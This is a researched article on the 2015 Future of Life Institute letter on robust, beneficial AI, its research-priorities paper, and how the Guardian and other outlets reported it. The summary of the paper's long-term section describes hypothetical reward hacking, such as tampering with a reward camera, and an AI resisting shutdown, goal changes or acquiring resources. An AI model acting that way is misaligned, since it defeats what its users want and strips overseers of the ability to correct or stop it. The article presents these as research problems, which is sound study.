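# The Guardian's Coverage of the 2015 AI Research Priorities Letter and Elon Musk's $10m Donation

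## What did the 2015 open letter ask for?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a four-paragraph open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and an attached twelve-page paper lists examples of such research. The signatories included many leading AI researchers, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Days after the letter appeared, Musk gave $10m to pay for this kind of work. The Guardian, like many other outlets, reported both the letter and the gift.

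### The institute and its conference

FLI was less than a year old at the time. It held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2014, according to FLI's *Our history*. The entry *Future of Life Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists five founders: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who did research in developmental psychology. Volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran FLI at first, according to its *About us*.

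Two University of Washington professors signed the letter. *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (University of Washington, 2015) described FLI as a volunteer organisation that sought to reduce existential risks and was then focusing on human-level AI. The letter does not use the term "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

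The letter grew out of the first conference of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) put the attendance at roughly 70 researchers. Conn (2015), in *2015*, FLI's review of its year, gives about 80, including industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months without alerting the press, and no reporters attended. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers wanted candid discussion and promised that nobody's statements would be shared outside the room without permission. Journalists who covered the letter a week later therefore had to rely on the letter, the attached paper and whatever participants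 chose to tell them.

The programme had four themes, each with a three-hour session: the economic impact of AI, the prospects for human-level AI, the "intelligence explosion", and law and ethics. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI system rapidly and repeatedly improves itself, with each version better than the last at making the next. The session on it was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and its speakers were Tallinn, Musk, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. The speakers in the other sessions were mostly economists, lawyers and AI developers.

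A participant wrote in a note for the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, that the letter circulated at the conference. Conn reports that essentially everyone there had signed it by the end. But Conn calls the attached paper the "key product" of the conference, and the letter is best understood as a short endorsement of that paper.

### The letter

The evidence favours 11 January 2015 as the letter's publication date, though sources disagree. FLI's own announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), carries that date. So does *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that helped to fund the conference. Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* (2015) also says the letter went online on Sunday 11 January. Other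 accounts give Monday 12 January, the day the Guardian and several other outlets ran their stories. FLI's current page for the letter shows 28 October 2015, which cannot be right, since the press had covered the letter nine months before. Conn mentions that FLI launched a new version of its website that October, and the conference page also has an October date, so both dates most likely record the move to the new site.

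There is no such doubt about the letter's wording. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reproduced the text on the day of release, and that copy matches both FLI's current page and the reprint, titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in the Winter 2015 issue of AI Magazine.

The letter opens with a short history of AI research. The signatories write that for about twenty years the field has centred on intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive and act in some environment, with "intelligence" being roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Shared theory, more data and more processing power have brought successes in tasks such as speech recognition, image classification and machine translation. Once abilities like these leave the laboratory, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment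 and leads to further improvement. The signatories see a "broad consensus" that research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. They call the potential benefits huge and consider the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They add that it is important to study how to reap these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", which is the only cautionary phrase in the letter.

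In the letter's third paragraph, the signatories recommend expanded research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial: "our AI systems must do ...". "Robust" here means that a system reliably does what its makers and users want. Until then, they write, the field had worked mostly on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". A better image classifier, for instance, helps whoever uses it, for whatever purpose. The recommended research would have to draw on economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science. The letter closes with the claim that this work is important and timely, and that researchers can start on it today.

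The signatories of the 2015 open letter did not ask for a pause, a ban, a new law or a limit on AI capabilities. The letter names no specific danger, and it does not mention extinction, superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at most cognitive tasks) or a sum of money.

The letter's mild wording let people sign for different reasons. Tegmark, who circulated it, wanted common ground between researchers who feared superintelligence and researchers who thought such fears were damaging their field's reputation. Selman was nearer to the second group. He told Popular Science that the purpose was to calm public hysteria about AI while raising near-term concerns. Krakovna told the magazine that FLI wanted to present AI researchers as responsible people "trying to build beneficial robots and AI". Both were unhappy with the first headlines when they spoke, so they may have emphasized the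 reassuring side, but the text of the letter supports their accounts.

### The near-term research

Only the attached paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, explained what the "pitfalls" were. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute. The version described here is dated 23 January 2015, twelve days after the letter's release, and a footnote refers to an "initial version", so reporters writing on 12 January may have read slightly different wording. A later revision appeared in AI Magazine in winter 2015 and is also available as a preprint, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It follows the January text closely but includes a few new passages,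 which matters when using it to check the January press coverage.

The near-term part takes up nearly four pages, compared with just under three for the long-term part, and begins with economics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark ask which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what will happen to the wages of less skilled workers and people in creative work. They note the argument that AI will greatly increase total wealth, but also the possibility that automation will concentrate income, with the resulting disparity falling unevenly along lines of race, class and gender. They want research on remedies that range from apprenticeships and tax reform to a basic income. They also point out that unemployment is different from leisure. Groups from the aristocrats of antiquity to many citizens of present-day Qatar have lived well without needing to work, and it would be useful to know why some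 such groups flourish. They suspect that GDP per head may be a poor guide to policy in a heavily automated economy.

The next research priorities are law and ethics. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Families of people who died could sue, while the people saved would never know that the cars had saved them, so lawsuits alone could make a technology fail even if it saved lives overall. Other questions are how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near-certainty of costly property damage, and what happens to privacy once software can interpret camera footage, phone calls and email.

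Russell and colleagues ask whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law and whether a ban would be enforceable, and they leave both questions open. The January text has a question about how to fit the weapons into the chain of command so that "responsibility and liability be distributed". In the revision by Russell and colleagues, the aim is instead for responsibility to stay with specific human actors, and they add a question about whether oppressors or terrorists would favour such weapons.

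The rest of the near-term part is computer science. It has four headings, each standing for a different way in which a system can fail:

- Verification is proving that a system has certain formally stated properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity is making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also behave in unwanted ways. ("Did I build the right system?")
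- Security is preventing deliberate manipulation by people who have no authority over the system.
- Control is keeping meaningful human command of a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?")

By 2015 engineers had mathematically verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify. A conventional program runs on a machine that the programmer understands completely, whereas a robot acts in surroundings that its designer knows only partly. Many AI systems also learn, so the designer can't inspect their eventual behaviour when writing the code. Statistical learning theory can guarantee that the error will be small with high probability, but mostly in simplified settings, and even there the amount of data required is impractically large.

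Validity is the least familiar of the four, and most of the long-term part depends on it. A verification theorem has the form "if φ, then ψ", where φ is a set of assumptions about the environment and ψ is a set of requirements on behaviour. Even if the theorem is correct, the system can still behave in unwanted ways because φ is false in the real world. It can also do so when φ holds and the system satisfies ψ, if ψ was the wrong requirement.

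Russell's textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, gives an example of the latter. An owner tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own dirt container. Suppose the room holds 50 grams of dirt. A robot that picks it all up and stops has collected 50 grams. A robot that repeatedly tips the dirt back onto the carpet and picks it up again has collected 500 grams after ten rounds. By the stated requirement, the second robot has done ten times as well, and an engineer could prove that it satisfies ψ better than the first. The room matches the assumptions in φ, the code has no bugs, and there is no intruder. But the owner wanted a clean floor, and the robot makes it dirty again every time it empties its container.

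This mistake is easy to fix by requiring a clean floor instead of a quantity of dirt collected, but no proof would have caught it. Verifying ψ itself would require a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check it against, and no such definition exists. Russell and colleagues add that errors of this sort are everywhere in software verification, where writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code. Selman described the same worry to Popular Science when he spoke of systems with "fairly high level goals" that might achieve them in ways nobody anticipated. The magazine gave the example of a mortgage company's software that digs so deep into an applicant's data that it breaks the law.

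On security, Russell and colleagues mainly argue that AI systems will become targets as they take on critical roles, and that attackers will probably use AI too. On control, their examples are vehicles and weapons. A car that drives itself most of the time needs a safe way to hand control back to a person, and they consider the design of that handover a promising research subject.

### The long-term research

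The second part of the paper concerns systems that could learn from experience as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks, a long-standing goal of some AI researchers. In 2015, opinions varied widely on whether they would succeed. Russell and colleagues do not try to settle the question, but they argue that the chance of success is not negligible and that this is enough to justify research.

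Their evidence is that confident denials have often been wrong. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Popular Science pointed to errors in the other direction, observing that the most promising applications of AI always seemed to be 10 or 20 years away. Together, these errors suggest that experts forecast technology badly. That is a reason to be uncertain, which still supports the argument because it requires only uncertainty.

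The paper compares research on the safety of very capable AI to home insurance. A modest premium makes sense if there is a non-negligible chance of the house burning down, even if the owner expects it won't. For example, if the yearly chance of a fire is one in a thousand and the house is worth £300,000, the expected loss is £300 a year, so a premium of about that size is reasonable. In the same way, society can sensibly pay for a modest amount of safety research without believing that very capable AI is likely.

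The insurance analogy works well as a reply to "this will probably never happen", but it is weaker in other respects. Insurers calculate odds from long records of past fires, and there were no records of machines surpassing human beings. Insurers are also bound by contract to pay, while safety research may turn up nothing useful or may come so early that it addresses the wrong kind of machine. These objections affect how much to spend and on what, but they weaken the case for spending something less, and Russell and colleagues ask only for a modest investment.

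Most of the long-term research that Russell and colleagues propose extends the four near-term problems to more powerful systems. The vacuum cleaner problem becomes the problem of "aligning" the values of powerful AI systems with those of people. A designer can rewrite the requirement for one household appliance, but for a system that acts across many domains, somebody would have to write down human preferences in general. They use the law to illustrate how hopeless that is. Nobody knows how to turn an entire body of law into a mathematical function for a machine to maximise, and a literal version would work badly anyway, because legislators assume that people will apply the rules flexibly, case by case.

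Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, seems to avoid the need to write everything down, but a sufficiently capable system may find that the surest way to a high reward is to manipulate the reward signal. The paper compares this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. If the vacuum cleaner's reward came from a camera pointed at the floor, for example, it could do very well by sticking a picture of a clean floor over the lens. One approach that might help is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers what a person wants by watching what they do.

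Control also becomes harder, even if a system has no malice or survival instinct. A system that selects whichever actions best complete its task has reason to avoid being switched off, because that would leave the task unfinished. For almost any task, it also helps to avoid changes to its goals and to acquire resources such as information, security and freedom of action. Systems that do not behave this way are called "corrigible", and Russell and colleagues judged research on them "tractable and useful". Suggestions include designing a system's goals so that it has no reason to prevent people from shutting it down, and giving it goals of limited scope.

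Two further proposals deal with what to do if all this fails or becomes too complicated to check. Researchers could build "containers", closed environments for AI systems whose behaviour might be harmful outside them. They could also study how to verify a system that repeatedly rewrites itself. This is difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove in the obvious way that a similar system is reliable without becoming inconsistent. Russell and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can overcome this obstacle.

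The intelligence explosion comes last, in about half a page made up mostly of quotations from other people. The first is from a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened in 2008–09 under Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, both of whom later signed the letter. The panel's subgroup on the subject reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Its members still felt that more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of the term. The second quotation, from the plan for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, is more worried in tone. It raises the possibility that people could "one day lose control of AI systems" to superintelligences that do not act as humans wish. It also raises the questions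 of whether such outcomes are possible and what research would help.

Anyone looking for alarming material could find it there, a few lines below the panel's doubts. Based on both quotations, Russell and colleagues recommend theoretical work and forecasting, including work that would "extend or critique" the approaches of groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worried about superintelligence for years. In the later version, they added a reply to people who had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest".

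## How did the Guardian and other outlets present the research agenda?

### The Guardian's headline

On 12 January 2015 the Guardian published a report by Alex Hern headlined "Experts including Elon Musk call for research to avoid AI 'pitfalls'". This discussion relies on the headline, not the full article, so how Hern treated the research agenda in detail remains open.

The headline's phrase "call for research" accurately summarizes the signatories' recommendation of "expanded research". By putting "pitfalls" in quotation marks, the Guardian attributed the word to the signatories instead of adopting it.

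The headline is also selective. The open letter mentions pitfalls at the end of a sentence about reaping AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but the headline omits the benefits and the word "potential". Someone who read only the headline would learn that experts saw problems ahead, but not that they also thought AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty.

Other British newspapers chose stronger words. The Independent's headline of the same day was worded almost identically, except that its signatories "call for research to avoid dangers of artificial intelligence", and the word "dangers" does not appear in the letter. The Telegraph said top scientists were calling for "caution", which they had not asked for. The Financial Times headline was "Scientists and investors warn on AI", but in the article below it, Tim Bradshaw observed that the letter was careful to cover positive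 and negative effects and was not fear-mongering.

The Guardian's AI coverage does not appear to have been unusually alarmist, judging by a later study. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) used software to analyse 3,098 articles published by four outlets between January 2010 and May 2021. The Guardian supplied 1,249 of them, the most of any outlet, and Hern was one of its few writers with over 20 articles in the sample. On a scale where lower scores mean a more negative tone, the Guardian averaged −0.02, compared with −0.15 for the New York Times, 0.08 for Wired and 0.32 for Gizmodo. The Guardian's scores had a standard deviation of 1.01, so its individual articles varied far more than the four averages did, and its average can't establish the tone of a single report.

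### Shadbolt's warning about "dumb-smart" programs

A different argument appeared in the Guardian on 22 January, ten days after Hern's report. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of the UK press, quotes the AI expert Nigel Shadbolt, who said that AI researchers were becoming aware of the perils of their work as well as the benefits. He argued that "dumb-smart" programs could, at a large enough scale, become an existential risk without any ability to reflect on what they were doing. He compared them to Ebola and HIV, which wreak havoc by copying themselves, without thinking.

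Shadbolt thus kept the highest stakes but left out superintelligence. His argument has something in common with the research priorities document's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that makes a mess because its instructions are bad, not because it is clever.

Nerlich's method can't fully support her description of Shadbolt as seemingly "a lone voice" in increasingly alarmist coverage. In June 2023 she searched the Nexis news database for articles that contained "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000, about 200 of them in UK newspapers. A search like this mostly finds articles featuring people who are worried about existential risk, and would miss a calm report on who should pay when a driverless car crashes.

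It could easily miss coverage of the January letter too, because the letter does not contain the phrase. Nerlich does not discuss that letter. Her account of 2015 begins with another, in which Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and for which she cites an August article.

### Five other reports

The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* has the least accurate headline of the five reports compared here. The signatories made no pledge, and they wanted more research. The most charitable reading of "rein in" is "keep under control". The opening sentence is better, but it still has scientists signing a letter "pledging to ensure artificial intelligence research benefits mankind".

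Live Science also had a misleading headline, "Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn". Its first sentence was more balanced, stating that AI could make lives easier but could pose a serious threat to society "if it were uncontrolled".

The news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was the plainest of the five. Its first sentence reports that scientists and entrepreneurs urged a renewed focus on safety and ethics "to prevent dangers to society".

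*Hawking and friends*, from the technology site The Register, has a headline that adapts the letter's demand that AI systems do what people want and adds the joke "\*Cough\* Don't enslave us \*cough\*". The article opens with a call for "greater caution in the use of artificial intelligence", the same mistake the Telegraph made.

ITPro's headline, *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, quotes the same word as the Guardian's but omits the call for research. The word "against" makes a research proposal sound closer to a protest.

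All five mentioned the benefits of AI, and none used the word "superintelligence". They differed over which problems to report and where to get the frightening material:

| Outlet | Benefits | Jobs | Legal liability | Weapons | Superintelligence or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Yes | Yes | No | No | Runaway AI, from an earlier interview with Hawking |
| AFP | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Loss of control, from the research priorities document |
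| The Register | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Human control, from the document; earlier warnings by Hawking and Musk |
| Live Science | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Control, from the document; earlier warnings by Hawking and Musk |
| ITPro | Yes | Yes | No | No | Earlier warnings by Hawking and Musk |

Jobs and weapons were popular subjects in 2015. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched US news from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of presenting AI. Two of them, "killer robots" and "world without work", had their largest share of AI articles in 2015. Liability was less popular, even though Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had illustrated it with a joke about 20,000 lawsuits.

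The coverage included the near-term problems, but in different proportions from the document. Russell and colleagues gave near-term research more space than long-term research, and gave the intelligence explosion only about half a page. The BBC gave one sentence to unemployment and one to long-term restraints, then devoted its last three paragraphs to Hawking's warning that an AI in charge of its own development could "take off on its own".

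That warning came from an interview in December 2014. So did Hawking's remark about the end of the human race, which every outlet in the table except AFP repeated in some form. Neither quotation is in the letter or the research priorities document.

AFP instead took its most worrying line from the document. Its listed concerns included people losing control of AI systems, which would then "no longer align with human wishes". This closely follows the passage from Stanford's hundred-year study that Russell and colleagues quote near the end of their paper. AFP's report appeared on 12 January, eleven days before the date on the surviving January version, so the first version very probably had that passage too. AFP made two small mistakes in attributing these concerns to the letter, which names no specific danger, and in writing "automatic weapons" where the document has autonomous ones.

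None of the five mentioned the other quotation in that half page, in which the AAAI panel reported its "overall skepticism". Only ITPro included a dissenting view, which came from outside the document. It quoted Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, who had called concerns about AI "misguided" the month before.

Outlets distorted the technical core of the agenda more than any other part. ITPro opened by saying that Hawking and Musk wanted robots to do "just what we tell them to". The letter's wording was "what we want them to do". The difference matters because the problem of validity is that a system can do what it was told without doing what people want, like the robot vacuum cleaner that tips dirt back onto the carpet.

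The BBC missed the same point when it described the long-term aim as limiting the damage if an AI system in charge of infrastructure "broke down". Breakdowns matter, but the long-term part of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* focuses mainly on systems that work as designed and pursue the wrong goal. The signatories had called the field's techniques neutral with respect to purpose, but Live Science made a different claim, that AI research had so far served "neutral" purposes and not beneficial ones.

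None of the five articles mentioned that a machine can cause trouble by doing exactly what it was told. They were quick reports on a short letter with a long attachment, so it would be unfair to expect them to explain formal specifications, but this simpler point would have fitted into a short article.

Two signatories who wrote for general readers avoided some of these mistakes. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* states that the signatories were "not calling for a ban on AI research and development", but it has "warning" in its headline and describes the letter as a call for "responsible oversight", which it was not.

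Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, wrote about the letter for the academic news site The Conversation. His example of long-term research, proving the formal properties of AI systems, was accurate, and none of the five reports used it. He thought that AI capable of threatening society was probably 30 or 40 years off, but admitted that researchers had been saying the same for the previous 30 or 40 years. Yet Walsh, like some reporters, introduced the subject through fears of AI, beginning with Hawking's remark about the end of the human race and going on to *Frankenstein* and *Terminator*.

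### The Popular Science essay

By 15 January, Popular Science had published an angry reply to the coverage, aimed at the BBC and the technology site CNET. CNET's report, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". Statt wrote that this was decades away, but that experts were already preparing for "when -- not if -- machines become smarter than people".

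Popular Science accused both outlets of doing as little reporting as possible. Neither had interviewed the people who put together the letter and its attachment, and both relied on old quotations from Hawking and Musk, who were not AI researchers. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, later made the second complaint more mildly, describing the AI knowledge of such prestigious commentators as "questionable". Popular Science went further, telling readers that many journalists "are lying to you".

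The essay's interviews are its most useful part. Krakovna was alarmed that the media had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. Selman, who had contributed to both the letter and the document, called an AI takeover "one angle that you could worry about", but "not that big of a worry for us".

Selman's reason was that people confuse what a computer could do in principle with what more resources will achieve in practice. The work needed to solve some problems grows exponentially. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. More computing power therefore need not lead to a sudden leap in ability. Selman thought "a few people" should study the question, much as a theoretical physicist might calculate the effects of a cosmic catastrophe.

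Selman's argument is a reason to doubt a sudden explosion, but it does not remove the case for safety research. According to the essay, there is nothing to guard against until somebody shows that such a catastrophe is possible in principle, whereas the research priorities document treats a non-negligible chance as enough. The essay's rule is incompatible with the "modest investment" that Russell and colleagues asked for, though Selman's "few people" may be compatible with it.

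The specific complaints about the two headlines are correct. The signatories did not pledge to rein in research or sign a letter to protect mankind from machines. Statt's "when -- not if" also overstates the chance of success, which Russell and colleagues describe in the document only as not negligible.

The essay's complaint about interviews is also fair, though it applies more widely than the essay suggests. None of the five reports in the table has a new interview with anyone who drafted the letter. Interviews were possible, since the Canadian broadcaster CBC had an explanation from Selman by 13 January. But AFP wrote a mostly accurate summary without interviews by using the attached document.

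The document's whole long-term section is about AI that outperforms people at most tasks, and it mentions superintelligence by name. The broader charge, that the press forced the subject onto a harmless letter, is therefore much weaker. Popular Science acknowledged that the document had a section on fears about superintelligence, and the article's author soon admitted in an update to having underplayed FLI's interest in them. Krakovna's phrase "almost exclusively" describes the worst headlines better than the articles, most of which also mentioned jobs or weapons.

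The accusation of lying has even less support. The essay describes the lack of interviews as a tactical decision, "whether conscious or not", but an unconscious decision is not a lie. Its author repeated the accusation on the discussion site Slashdot in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* (malachiorion, 2015), writing that reporters were getting the story "wrong on purpose". Neither text offers evidence of intent. Haste, which the essay also criticizes, explains the mistakes just as well.

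The essay also describes "most AI coverage" as worse than a carnival sideshow, which is hard to reconcile with the figures from Imbrie and colleagues. Of 125,567 US articles that mentioned AI, only 2.6 per cent used any of their four frames, and much of the rest was routine business news. This suggests that sensational writing was a small part of the total, though there could still have been a good deal of it, since their search terms might have missed a headline like CNET's.

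Popular Science did not name the Guardian, and its criticism does not fit the Guardian's headline, "Call for research to avoid AI 'pitfalls'". The headline does not mention a pledge, a takeover or restrictions on research, and its one cautionary word, "pitfalls", comes from the signatories. A critic could still fairly object that the benefits are missing and that Musk is the only expert named.

FLI's announcement, by Galef, lists a sample of 13 outlets that covered the letter. The Guardian's absence from the list shows little, because AFP, The Register and ITPro are missing too. FLI was also evidently not choosing the reports it liked best, since the list includes the BBC and CNET alongside the essay that attacked them.

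## Which signatories did the coverage put first?

The only signatory in the Guardian's headline was Elon Musk, who is 37th on FLI's list of prominent signatories. Most other outlets began with Stephen Hawking, who is 46th.

### The order of FLI's list

The list of signatories on FLI's website, below the text of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, opens with Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich (then president of the AAAI) and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The three founders of DeepMind, a British AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, appear soon afterwards. They are followed by Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances in AI. Everyone in the first 35 places worked in AI or was studying it. The first person from outside the field is Jaan Tallinn of Skype, followed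 immediately by Musk. Hawking is one place below Nick Bostrom, in a group made up mostly of academics from other subjects.

FLI probably arranged the letter's early signatories by hand and chose to put AI researchers at the top. AI Magazine's reprint of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* lists the names, in its editor's words, "in order and as they signed", but the first 56 fall into rough blocks of AI professors and company founders, then AI students, then technology entrepreneurs and investors, then academics from other fields, then staff of two institutes that study AI risk. People rarely sign a letter in such groups. The order of the later names looks haphazard, as one would expect if they were listed as people signed. Most of FLI's own founders are near the end of the magazine's list, where Max Tegmark, who circulated the letter, is 100th.

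FLI's publicity had the same emphasis. Galef's announcement, headlined "AI Leaders Sign Open Letter", credited "top AI researchers from industry and academia". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began its notice with Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz, and mentioned Hawking and Musk near the end, as two of its advisers.

### The order in the press

Most reporters reversed this order. Besides the outlets already discussed, Hawking came first in CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, in TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* (2015) and in Business Standard's *Scientists warn of dangers of artificial intelligence*, which relayed the Independent's story. Musk came first in World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015) and in Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial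 Intelligence Dangers* (2015).

| Outlet | First signatories mentioned |
|---|---|
| AFP | Hawking, Tallinn, Musk |
| BBC | Hawking, Musk |
| Business Standard | Hawking, Musk |
| CIO | Hawking, Musk, Tallinn |
| Gizmodo | Hawking, Musk |
| ITPro | Hawking, Musk |
| Live Science | Hawking, Musk |
| TechCentral.ie | Hawking, Musk |
| The Register | Hawking, Musk, the physicist Frank Wilczek |
| Latin Post | Musk, Hawking |
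| World Book | Musk, Hawking |
| CNET (Statt) | DeepMind's co-founders, MIT professors, company researchers |
| The Conversation | "Top AI researchers", with Hawking and Musk in brackets |
| University of Washington | Its own professors Ryan Calo and Daniel Weld, then Hawking and Musk |

Eleven of the fourteen pieces of coverage named Hawking or Musk first. The fourteen are not a random sample, but the pattern is too strong for that to matter much.

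The articles often left out the AI researchers entirely, which matters more than the order of names. AFP, the BBC, Gizmodo, ITPro and The Register name no AI researcher among the signatories in their text, though ITPro mentions "three co-founders of DeepMind" and Gizmodo printed a screenshot of part of the list. Live Science names Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, in its last paragraph. CIO named the most, with LeCun, Norvig and all three DeepMind founders. None of these seven articles mentions Russell, who was first on the list and a co-author of the research priorities document. The Register did name Wilczek, a Nobel laureate who is 98th in AI Magazine's list, and the actor Morgan Freeman, who had not signed.

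Two of the three exceptions have simple explanations. Walsh, who wrote The Conversation's article, is an AI researcher and number 20 on the list, and a university naturally puts its own staff first. The third, CNET's report, led with AI specialists but was still among the most alarming, with its "sociopathic supercomputer", so naming specialists first did not by itself make a story calmer.

In a tweet to his 1.44 million followers on 11 January, Musk credited the letter to the "world's top artificial intelligence developers". Latin Post opened by saying that Musk and Hawking had "issued" the letter, and quoted his tweet only later.

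### How many people signed

The early reports also differ on the number of signatories. Live Science and ITPro reported "dozens", as did TechCentral.ie as late as 15 January, although AFP had reported "hundreds" on 12 January. More precise figures came later, including one in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015).

| Signatures | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 11 January 2015 |
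| More than 150 | The Register | 12 January 2015 |
| More than 1,000 | CIO | Probably January 2015 |
| Over 6,000 | University of Georgia | 2015 |
| Nearly 7,000 | AI Magazine's reprint | Winter 2015 |
| Over 8,000 | FLI's page, in the text | Undated |
| 11,251 | FLI's page, on the counter | 2026 |

CIO's article is undated, but *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists CIO among the outlets that had covered the letter by 1 February. The "over 8,000" on FLI's website is evidently an old figure that nobody updated when the counter changed.

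Most of the early disagreement over the number of signatories arose because FLI let anyone sign the letter online. Gizmodo reported that hundreds of people had added their names within a few days, so two reporters who checked the list hours apart could give different totals and both be right. The counts also covered different groups. CSER's "over 70" includes only AI scientists and AI safety researchers, while AFP's "hundreds" refers to "the world's leading scientists and entrepreneurs", a generous description of a list that was open to the public.

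The later totals are a poor measure of expert opinion. By the end of 2015, according to AI Magazine's editor, the signatories included artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals as well as computer scientists. The growth from 70 names to 11,251 shows that the letter attracted public support, but the first few dozen names already showed that AI researchers agreed with it.

FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* had 134,015 signatures in 2026, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter. It also asks for much more than the letter did, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support.

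### Why Hawking and Musk made news

Both men had warned about AI during 2014, and the press had reported their warnings widely. The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* on 1 May 2014, according to a blog at the University of Nottingham. Hawking wrote the article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, prompted by the release of a Johnny Depp film. The four argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history but might be the last, unless people learned how to avoid the risks. They saw no fundamental limit to what machines could achieve, because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain.

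Their main complaint was neglect. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would not simply reply that they would leave the lights on. Yet the world was treating AI more or less that way, with little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes, including FLI.

Eight months before the open letter, The Independent's headline attributed the article to Hawking alone, although Russell was the AI researcher among the four.

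The 2015 letter also repeats, almost word for word, the article's sentence about the huge potential benefits of magnifying human intelligence. In the 2014 article, that sentence ended with the eradication of "war, disease, and poverty", and the next warned that AI might be humanity's last great event. The letter leaves out war and replaces the warning with only "potential pitfalls". All four of the article's authors signed the letter. A journalist who remembered the article therefore had some reason to see the letter as a politer version of the same case, even though many of the other signatories had never made that case.

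Musk's best-known warning came in October 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". CSER published a longer extract, in which he compared AI developers to a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned, which Musk said "doesn't work out". He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level.

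Hawking's remark about the end of the human race followed in December. In The Conversation, Walsh found it "somewhat ironic" that Hawking had made the remark while welcoming smarter predictive software for his own speech system. By then, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the two men's comments and Bostrom's book on superintelligence had "the media buzzing".

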